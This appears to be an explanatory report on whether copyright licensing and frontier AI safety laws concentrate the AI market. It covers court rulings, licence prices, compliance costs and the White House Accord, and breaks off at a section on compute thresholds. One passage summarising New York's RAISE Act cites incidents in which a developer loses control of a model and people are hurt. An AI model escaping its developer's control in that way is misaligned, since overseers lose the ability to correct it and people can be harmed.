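# Do data licensing and compliance rules concentrate frontier AI, and what follows for safety

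## The question, the rules and the frontier AI market

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge collections of text, images and computer code. Copyright covers much of that material, and courts and legislatures in several countries are working out whether developers must pay to use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that a few jurisdictions had also begun to require some AI risk management practices by law, though most risk management was still voluntary. Licensing and safety rules both cost developers money, and critics of both argue that only a few rich companies will be able to afford them.

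Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time. The objection to rules on data and safety is that they make frontier models more expensive to build, so fewer companies build them, and that having fewer developers then changes how safe AI is.

People who accept both steps still disagree about whether the change is for better or worse. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) sets out both possibilities. Companies under pressure from rivals may skimp on safety research and release models early, and a regulator can watch three developers more easily than thirty. But a few firms with monopoly profits can afford to build more powerful models sooner, and they have more influence when governments write the rules.

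Either step can fail while the other holds. A rule may cost too little to drive any developer out, or may let newcomers in by giving them access to works that publishers would otherwise sell only to the biggest buyers. Concentration could still matter for safety, but the rule would not be its cause. Or a rule may remove half the developers and leave the danger unchanged, because those that remain race just as hard. Anyone who opposes a copyright payment on safety grounds therefore needs separate evidence for each step.

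### Costs, entry and concentration

A barrier to entry is a cost or restriction that a newcomer faces and that established firms avoid, have already paid or can spread over more sales. The barrier people usually suspect is a fixed cost, which does not grow with a firm's output. Suppose a safety law requires a $50 million compliance programme. That is half the yearly revenue of a company with $100 million in sales, but only 0.5 per cent for a company with $10 billion. Vipra and Korinek argued that much of the burden of AI regulation in general is fixed, so large companies carry it more easily.

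A royalty is a payment for using a work, and it rises with use, output or revenue. A royalty of 5% of revenue takes the same share from both companies, so it does not favour larger companies in the way that a flat fee does, though it can still bankrupt a firm with thin margins.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. Take four developers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales:

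40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the smallest firm closes and its customers split evenly between the top two, the shares become 45%, 35% and 20%, and the index rises to 3,650. A monopoly scores 10,000.

The index depends on accurate market shares, which are hard to measure in AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of their earlier paper, gives shares of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. OpenAI's own products had 39% and Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models, had 30%. Together they add 2,421 points to the index if counted as two firms and 4,761 if counted as one supplier. Meta's Llama models were free to download and earned no revenue, so they add nothing to the index, however many people used them.

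### The rules

Data rules differ in who may say no and who sets the price.

- **Exceptions.** Fair use, a US doctrine, allows some copying without permission, and judges decide case by case whether a given use qualifies. Other countries write exceptions for data analysis into their statutes. A developer under an exception pays no licence fee, though it may pay a good deal to its lawyers.
- **Opt-outs.** The law permits copying unless the owner objects, as EU law does for commercial text and data mining. The developer must then find the objections and filter out the works.
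- **Negotiated licences.** Developer and owner agree on a price. This suits a newspaper group or a picture library better than it suits millions of individual writers; the prices themselves come in the next section.
- **Collective licences.** One organisation grants permission on behalf of many owners, as music societies do for radio stations, which spares the developer thousands of separate deals.
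- **Statutory licences.** The law grants permission to any user who pays a rate set by a public body. The owner cannot refuse, and a start-up gets the same works as Google.

Safety rules range from paperwork to a veto.

- **Disclosure.** A developer must publish or file information about its models, its safety plans or its accidents.
- **Evaluation.** It must test a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. The tests cost about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.
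- **Audit.** An outside party checks the developer's tests and conduct, which adds a fee and some loss of secrecy.
- **Prior approval.** A regulator must consent before a company trains or releases a model. Here the main cost may be delay, which matters in an industry where companies replace their best models every few months.

Many safety laws apply only to developers whose training computation exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. By setting this threshold, legislators decide which developers must pay for compliance.

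### The market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field, and Meta has a reasonable claim to fourth place, but the order depends on the measure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge into one score. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On Arena, a site where users vote blind between two answers, Google held the top three places that month, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

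The leader also changes quickly. Anthropic held first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 27 October. Google had taken it by the first week of November (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*), and Anthropic had it back by the 17th.

A larger group of companies, most of them Chinese, trails the leaders. It includes Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Tencent. Several of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag seems longer for hacking ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate of four to seven months from the UK government's AI safety institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight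 models* gives six to seven months as of October.

The gap is wider on harder tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, with most of the weight on private or held-out questions, the best closed model's lead over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights, and the best downloadable models scored 32, against 58 for the leader. Moonshot published the weights within two weeks, which cut that gap from 26 points to 12. The difference is small in Arena's user votes. The best Chinese model there, Kimi K3, ranked 22nd in November but trailed the leader by only 39 points, which on Arena's scale means users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

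Computing power is the largest expense for all of them. The estimates that economists use are for older models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost over $100 million to train. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra later that year, and a finding that computing costs for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. Three more years at that pace would raise the cost to nearly $4 billion. Epoch AI estimates slower growth, of two to three times a year, which would take the largest models past $1 billion by 2027. Both figures are projections, and the estimates behind them usually leave out failed and trial runs. Developers have meanwhile announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, as Bengio and colleagues note, although those data centres also serve customers.

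### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In symbols, C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q. Railways are the textbook case, because a second track beside the first is expensive to build and carries the same passengers. If AI works this way, the industry will shrink to a few firms whatever the law requires.

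In 2023 Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal and each answer costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as use grows, and a newcomer must reach a large scale before it can match the incumbent's prices. One model can also serve many industries with small adjustments, and the early firms had already secured scarce chips, engineers and private data. Vipra and Korinek added that a single producer would be most efficient, since a second would repeat the same training at the same expense, but that a single producer could then charge high prices. They limited the argument to the top of the market and expected fierce competition behind the frontier, where chips and engineers are easier to obtain.

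The paper described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. Fourteen months later, that lead was gone. In their revision, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4 and found that prices barely covered running costs. They still worried that the market would concentrate in the long run if the cost of staying at the frontier grew faster than the industry's income. Suppose the industry earns $12 billion a year after running costs, and each firm must spend $2 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support six firms. If that income doubles in a year while the cost per firm triples, the market can support four, and after another such year only two. Korinek and Vipra did not claim to know whether income or costs would grow faster.

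In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*, the legal scholars Goldstein and Salib (2026) think the worry is misplaced. They too start by comparing cost with the size of the market. If GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, as some have guessed, and answering users cost OpenAI perhaps $5 billion, then expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025 was easily enough to cover both.

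Goldstein and Salib's main argument concerns companies that copy the leaders a few months later. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $100 million model costs about $16 million after 21 months, which is the time between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on the final training of V3, a considerably better model than GPT-4. Critics pointed out that this figure omits research costs. Goldstein and Salib answer that the GPT-4 figure omits them too, and that others can now reuse DeepSeek's research. Performance also rises very slowly with computing power, so a developer that accepts slightly lower performance saves a lot. They compare this to a railway whose track halves in price every eight months, so that the first company's head start would soon be worth little.

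Goldstein and Salib also doubt that popular products extend their lead by collecting more user data. Developers now improve their models mostly by setting them hard problems with checkable answers, and chat logs help little with that. Some customers also prefer Claude and others ChatGPT, so a single product is unlikely to take the whole market.

The case is strong for models a few months old and weaker for the newest. Followers can save money only if the leaders' methods reach them, and the leading companies publish far less than they did before 2022. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that Goldstein and Salib do not answer: a company with better models can use them to build the next ones faster and pull away from its imitators. A small gap in measured performance also does not always stay small, as results on Artificial Analysis' harder tests suggest. Still, the two sides are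 closer than their papers' titles imply. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the frontier, with xAI as a "maybe", and they regard a little market power there as a useful reward for innovation. Vipra and Korinek predicted a crowded field behind a small group of leaders, which fairly describes the market in late 2026.

### Why the effect of a rule is hard to see

Computing costs alone reduce the number of frontier developers, and they are much larger than most costs a law might add. If a developer's next model costs $1 billion to train, a rule that costs $50 million a year adds 5%. If training costs triple by the following year, the increase is $2 billion, forty times the cost of the rule. If the developer then gives up, its accounts will not show that the rule was to blame. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each made a deal to take on key staff from a smaller AI company (Inflection,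 Adept and Character.ai, respectively), and Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part. If a licensing law had come into force that spring, people could easily have blamed it for these deals.

Compute thresholds make it harder to isolate the effect of regulation. A law that applies above a certain amount of computation covers, by design, the companies that spend the most on computing, so a researcher who compares regulated developers with exempt ones is also comparing richer companies with poorer ones. A convincing test needs another source of variation, such as a rule that changed for only some of a group of similar firms. Most good examples come from older industries.

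The cost of complying with a rule also determines which developers it burdens. A cost of $50 million is negligible for a frontier developer, but it is ten times the training budget of a company that trains a model for $5 million. A flat charge could therefore leave all the leaders in place and put the companies behind them out of business. A rule with a high compute threshold would burden only the leaders, because it exempts the companies behind them.

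The number of developers at the frontier and the number close behind it affect safety in different ways. The leaders determine when a new and possibly dangerous ability first exists, and the followers determine how soon many others have it, which is within four to seven months on the estimates above. When a follower publishes its weights, users can remove the safeguards, as Semafor notes. The supply of followers depends on company strategy as well as cost. Goldstein and Salib list Meta among the providers of open models, but Epoch AI records Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. The number of open-weight developers can therefore fall even if no rule drives a company out of business.

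## Contracts and settlements: what training data costs

Copyright raises a developer's costs only where the law gives owners a right they can sell, and whether US law does so remains unsettled. The few fair use rulings on AI so far have depended on how the company got the works and what it built with them. Publishers and AI companies have signed contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars before the law is settled.

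### What US courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, two days apart and for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, because the purpose of the training was to produce new writing. He also approved of Anthropic buying printed books and scanning them. But Anthropic had downloaded millions of other books from pirate sites, and Alsup held that keeping those copies in a permanent library was not fair use.

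In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had little evidence that its models hurt sales of their books. He thought better-prepared authors would often win, since a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones. Chhabria also rejected the argument that having to pay would stop AI development, because companies that expect to earn billions or trillions of dollars from these products will find a way to pay. He is probably right about Meta, but his reasoning may not hold for a company with no revenue.

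The next important ruling involved such a small company. Three University of Toronto students founded ROSS Intelligence to build a search engine that answers legal questions with passages from court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in the headnotes, the short summaries its editors write for the legal database Westlaw. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of headnotes to write roughly 25,000 training memos. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a panel of the Third Circuit appeals court that this was not fair use. ROSS had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and hoped to replace it. The panel upheld a finding that ROSS infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

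The trial judge recorded that ROSS first asked for a licence, and that Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS shut down in January 2021, years before either court ruled on fair use, and blamed the lawsuit for its failure to raise more money. Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes. This is a clear example of copyright keeping a newcomer out of an AI market for reasons unrelated to the price of a licence.

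It is less clear how far the example applies to frontier AI. A newspaper that sells its archive to OpenAI is not usually building a rival to ChatGPT, so it has less reason to refuse. Google and Meta have more reason to refuse, because they own large stores of videos and posts and also compete with any new frontier developer.

Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. It was the first by a US appeals court on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan took the ruling as a warning to the makers of generative models (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). But Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that ROSS's tool was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions,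 so OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a different case. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft may test that argument. They were still pending in November (Authors Alliance, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). In its October filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that courts in the US and elsewhere have not authoritatively resolved how copyright applies to AI training (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, 2026).

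### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range for wilful infringement. The case covered roughly 480,000 works, so damages could have run from $360 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*), or about $3,000 per work before legal fees. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

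Anthropic paid about $3,000 per book to end a claim about where it got its copies. The settlement gave it no licence to train future models on them, so $3,000 is not the price of training on a book. Buying and scanning books, the lawful route under Alsup's ruling, was far cheaper. If buying and scanning a second-hand book costs $10, the same 480,000 books would cost $4.8 million, about a third of 1% of the settlement.

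The settlement is a poor example of a barrier to entry, because an established company paid it and a newcomer can avoid a comparable bill by buying its books. Small companies that have already copied from pirate sites are the ones at risk, because damages depend on the number of works, not the size of the defendant. A bill that Anthropic could pay would bankrupt most of the companies trying to catch up with it.

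Anthropic may face further copyright costs from two suits brought by music publishers. The first, filed in October 2023, covered around 500 works. The publishers expect the second to be among the largest copyright cases ever brought in the US outside a class action.

### What licences cost

The best-known licence prices come from press reports and company statements, which Quartz has gathered. Most of the deals cover more than training.

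| Seller and buyer | Date of deal | Reported price | What else the buyer or seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250m across five years | News in ChatGPT's answers; part of the payment is in credits for OpenAI's technology |
| Reddit and Google | Early 2024 | About $60m a year | A continuous feed of new posts |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20m to $25m a year | Summaries and excerpts in Amazon's products |
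| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13m a year for three years | Summaries of current stories in ChatGPT |
| Financial Times and OpenAI | April 2024 | $5m to $10m a year | Summaries and quotations in ChatGPT |
| Wiley and an unnamed company | Fiscal 2024 | $23m | Mainly older books for training |

Reddit's figure is firmer than most of these because the company disclosed it to investors. Its data licences were worth a total of $203 million over terms of two to three years. That comes to between $68 million and $102 million a year from all buyers, and Google's payments would make up most of it.

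Wiley's price is the closest to a price for training alone. The news deals also cover live access, which a chatbot needs to answer questions about current events no matter how its developer trained it. Their headline prices therefore overstate the cost of training data. The News Corp figure is further inflated because it includes credits, which cost OpenAI less than their face value to provide.

Exclusivity would matter more to a newcomer than price, because no offer would get it data that a rival had licensed exclusively. News Corp has licensed its journalism to both OpenAI and Meta, so OpenAI did not buy exclusive rights to it. The picture library Shutterstock has also sold to several large technology companies, for $25 million to $50 million each.

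Buyers are also changing how they pay. Quartz describes the deals of 2023 and 2024 as mostly flat annual fees, while under newer contracts AI companies often pay a publisher each time their systems fetch its work to answer a question. Reddit has discussed a price that rises as its posts become more useful to AI answers. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in July 2025 that the company's archive had become bigger and more essential since the first deals. The start-up ProRata pays publishers half the revenue from its AI search product.

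### Data costs beside revenue and computing

Anthropic's filings show how small these sums are for a leading developer. The $1.5 billion settlement equals about a third of the company's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was $17 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026, citing the amended filing of 2 November). At that rate, it took in the amount of the settlement every eight days.

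Computing costs are much larger. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, and the settlement is less than 0.2% of that. In the week between its two filings, its stated commitment to Google's cloud service rose by $6.8 billion, more than four times the settlement. The company also spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice. It gave this and $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme as main reasons for its operating loss.

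Data spending is harder to find in the filings than computing spending. Anthropic describes "substantially all" of its commitments as related to computing and infrastructure. Content licences can therefore be only a small share of the total, but 1% of $895 billion is still about $9 billion, so payments to publishers could be large. The newsletter writer アヨハタ (2026) noted in *Anthropic上場申請書類 書籍スキャンについての言及はわずか* that Anthropic wrote little about scanning books in its filing.

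The company could afford to pay much more. It had $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A licensing rule would threaten such a company only if it cost far more than any known contract.

### The same licences for a large and a small developer

A developer that bought yearly licences from News Corp, Reddit, the New York Times, Axel Springer and the Financial Times at the prices in the table would pay between $148 million and $158 million a year, or roughly $150 million.

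OpenAI can serve as the example of a large buyer. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to a leaked financial statement described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The small buyer is a hypothetical company with annual costs of $100 million and revenue of $40 million.

| Form of the fee | OpenAI pays | Share of OpenAI's costs | Small developer pays | Share of its budget |
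|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price | $150m | 0.44% | $150m | 150% |
| 1.15% of revenue | $150m | 0.44% | $0.46m | 0.46% |
| 1.15% of revenue, with a $5m minimum | $150m | 0.44% | $5m | 5% |

OpenAI could easily pay the flat price, but the small developer would still be $50 million short after spending its whole budget on licences. A percentage of revenue would cost OpenAI the same amount and place almost the same burden on both companies. Adding a minimum payment would bring back part of the small developer's disadvantage. This simple arithmetic suggests that legislators should care about the form of a fee as much as the price. Economists have also modelled how the form of a fee changes the number of firms in a market.

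The flat-price row overstates the problem in one respect, because no seller gains by quoting $150 million to a company that cannot pay it, and a small developer may want only one archive. At OpenAI's price, a Financial Times license alone would take 5% to 10% of the imaginary company's budget. The company could afford that with difficulty, and the newspaper might accept less.

Percentage fees add up when many owners charge them. If fifty publishers each took 1% of revenue, a developer would lose half its revenue. A developer that gives its model away would owe nothing, which publishers are unlikely to accept. A single rate for all works, divided among the owners, would keep the total from growing with the number of owners, which is the appeal of collective and statutory licences.

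The example also depends on licensing from only five sellers, who own a small part of the text that frontier models are trained on. If a complete set of licences cost a hundred times as much, the bill would be $15 billion a year, or 44% of OpenAI's costs. A flat fee that large would threaten some of the leading developers as well.

### Who gets a deal

Karina Montoya and a co-author studied the licensing market for journalism in 2026 for the Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies. The co-author's summary of the study, *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026), describes a market with three tiers.

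The top tier of data licensing consists of confidential contracts between large AI companies and nationally or globally known publishers, which are also the publishers most able to sue. The second tier consists of more than a dozen intermediaries. They block unauthorised crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and sell access by the page or share out revenue. They include start-ups such as TollBit and ProRata and, increasingly, large firms such as Microsoft and Cloudflare, which operates much of the web's infrastructure. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters, publishers in languages other than English and individual writers make up the third tier, and they are almost entirely absent from the market.

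Even publishers with licensing contracts often negotiate without knowing how an AI company uses their work, how often, or how much the company earns from it. The contracts have not protected their web traffic. Publishers with contracts at first received many more clicks from AI products than publishers without them. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, as click-through rates from these products fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

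Montoya and her co-author mainly studied whether publishers get paid, so their findings are less informative about whether small AI developers can buy training data. The pay-per-page licensing they describe would help a start-up, which could begin with a small bill and wouldn't need a team of lawyers to negotiate with each publisher. But Google and Microsoft increasingly run the licensing systems while also selling AI products, and Montoya and her co-author worry that technical standards and control of data will lock publishers in even without exclusive contracts. If that happens, a new developer may have to buy its training data through a competitor.

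They favour remedies such as collective licences and statutory licences at set rates. The co-author prefers a statutory system that publishers may leave to make their own deals. A new developer might still lack access to the most valuable archives, because the owners of those archives have the most to gain from leaving.

### What price records leave out

Secrecy limits all of this evidence. Journalists and companies tend to disclose large totals but rarely the terms that matter for competition, such as a promise not to sell to others or a right to match a rival's offer. Estimates of the whole market are not much help either. Quartz cites one firm that valued the market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025 and another that valued licensing alone at $4.8 billion. Licensing is only part of that market, so the two firms must be measuring different things.

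Today's prices also depend on the unsettled law. Suppose a developer would pay up to $100 million for an archive if it needed permission to use it, and sees a 40% chance that courts will require permission. It might pay about $40 million now for the training rights, plus something to avoid a lawsuit. If the courts then reject fair use, the archive could sell for up to $100 million. Existing contracts may therefore understate what a strict licensing rule would cost, although a rate set by statute could lower the price.

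Most works have no price because nobody has negotiated a licence for them. They include millions of old forum posts, out-of-print books and small websites, whose owners often can't be found. If a rule required permission for every work, developers would have to leave these out. That would hurt newcomers more than companies that had already trained on the material, unless the rule also made those companies pay for past copying.

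The largest gap in the record of contracts and settlements is the companies that were never founded because of data prices. A founder who sees the News Corp price and decides to build an app on top of Claude instead leaves no contract or settlement to count. A list of completed deals includes only buyers who could afford them, so it would look much the same whether high prices had deterred no newcomers or fifty. Licensing is not always a condition of entry, since a few groups have trained models only on material they had permission to use.

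## Compliance estimates: what safety laws cost developers

Some training data has a published price, but most of the work developers must do under a safety law, such as testing models and filing reports, is never invoiced. Estimates of its cost depend on which companies the law covers and what it requires of each.

### Who must comply

The main laws are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three use a compute threshold, counted in arithmetic operations, to pick out the most powerful models.

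| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | Any developer above the threshold, whatever its revenue |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers above the threshold with revenue over $500m |
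| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers above the threshold with revenue over $500m |

The EU requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption then no longer applies. The developer must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

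EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is hard on small companies because the maximum is €15 million for any developer with turnover below €500 million. For a company that sells €20 million a year, that is nine months of sales.

The two American laws have been close copies since March 2026, when New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act requires any developer above the compute threshold to publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, such as when it loses control of a model and someone is hurt.

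Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models. New York also makes them register and pay a share of the running costs of a new oversight office.

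The amendments to New York's law cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million (previously $10 million), and each later one up to $3 million (previously $30 million). California's limit is $1 million per violation.

Illinois has since passed a law requiring an independent audit of safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), which neither California nor New York requires. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

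### Federal preemption

Congress could override all three state laws but has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes other routes the White House has tried since. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

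The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The July version would have stopped states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That clause was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). In November Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in force. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats take control of the House in January.

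States can also weaken their own laws without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. A developer planning for 2027 therefore has to prepare for New York's law without knowing how long it will last.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control and audit that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

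1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all the others.

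The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The later section on models of racing covers whether such a pact slows development.

For now the accord imposes no costs on newcomers, since only the signatories agreed to it. That could change, because the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and acknowledged in the text that governments may eventually write the measures into law. A standard written by six of the world's richest companies would suit those that already have audit departments and independent directors, while a start-up with three founders and an investor on its board would have to recruit a committee to comply.

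### What the estimates count

The European Commission published a cost estimate with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. Its consultants listed the tasks the draft required, estimated the hours for each and multiplied by wages. The Commission expected an average "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, to need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together that is 5% to 9% of the €170,000 it costs to supply such a system.

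In the same year, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, put the cost to a small business selling a high-risk system far higher, at up to €400,000, in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, meaning the staff and procedures a company uses to check its own work. The consultants had priced this separately at up to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain, which together roughly equal Mueller's figure. The Commission's smaller number leaves out both sums, which is fair for a medical device maker that already has such a system but not for a start-up that has none.

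Both estimates are a poor guide to compliance costs for frontier AI. EU lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after 2021, and a frontier model costs thousands of times as much as a €170,000 system. The dispute still shows how much an estimate can depend on assumptions about what a company would have done without the law.

That question matters even more for the American laws. New York's legislature found that the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a developer meet the reporting duty with the model card it would publish anyway. The added cost for OpenAI or Google may therefore be close to nothing, while a company writing its first plan would have to pay the full cost.

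Paperwork is probably the cheapest part of compliance. If a large developer employs five people to write its plans and reports, at $400,000 each including overheads, it spends $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic took in $2 million about every 15 minutes.

**Evaluations** cost more because they recur. If testing a model for dangerous abilities costs $1 million, a company that releases six new or substantially modified models a year spends $6 million annually. Only the EU law directly requires the tests. The American laws require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow that description, so a company has some control over how much it spends.

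**Security** is the hardest cost to attribute. New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer's plan to cover the protection of unreleased model weights, but it doesn't set a standard of protection. Good security can be very expensive, and because developers also want it to keep their work from rivals, no one can say how much of the cost is due to the Act.

The price of outside audits will depend on how many qualified auditors there are. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new federal official would license auditors, and the largest developers would have to give these auditors access to unredacted records at any time. If only two or three firms get licences, they could charge a great deal. The bill would also require a yearly report on the market for these auditors and their independence from the industry.

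### Delay

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. The company had paused some training and shelved a model that autumn. It set these requirements itself, so no safety law caused these disruptions, but a law that held up releases could have similar effects.

If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 10%, a month's delay would cost the company about $109 million in sales, based on its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. That is more than fifty times the hypothetical paperwork cost. OpenAI would also risk losing customers to a rival that released first. Delay hurts a small developer differently, by using up its investors' money. The hypothetical company from the last section, with costs of $100 million a year, would spend more than $8 million during a month of waiting.

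None of the enacted safety laws requires a regulator's approval before a model is released. New York lets developers publish their transparency report on the day a model comes out. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Developers might never face such an order, but an estimate of the bill's cost that counted only paperwork would omit the largest possible expense, a suspension.

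### Do thresholds spare newcomers?

Supporters of these laws often answer the concentration argument by pointing to the thresholds. This answer is mostly right for the American laws but weaker for the EU's.

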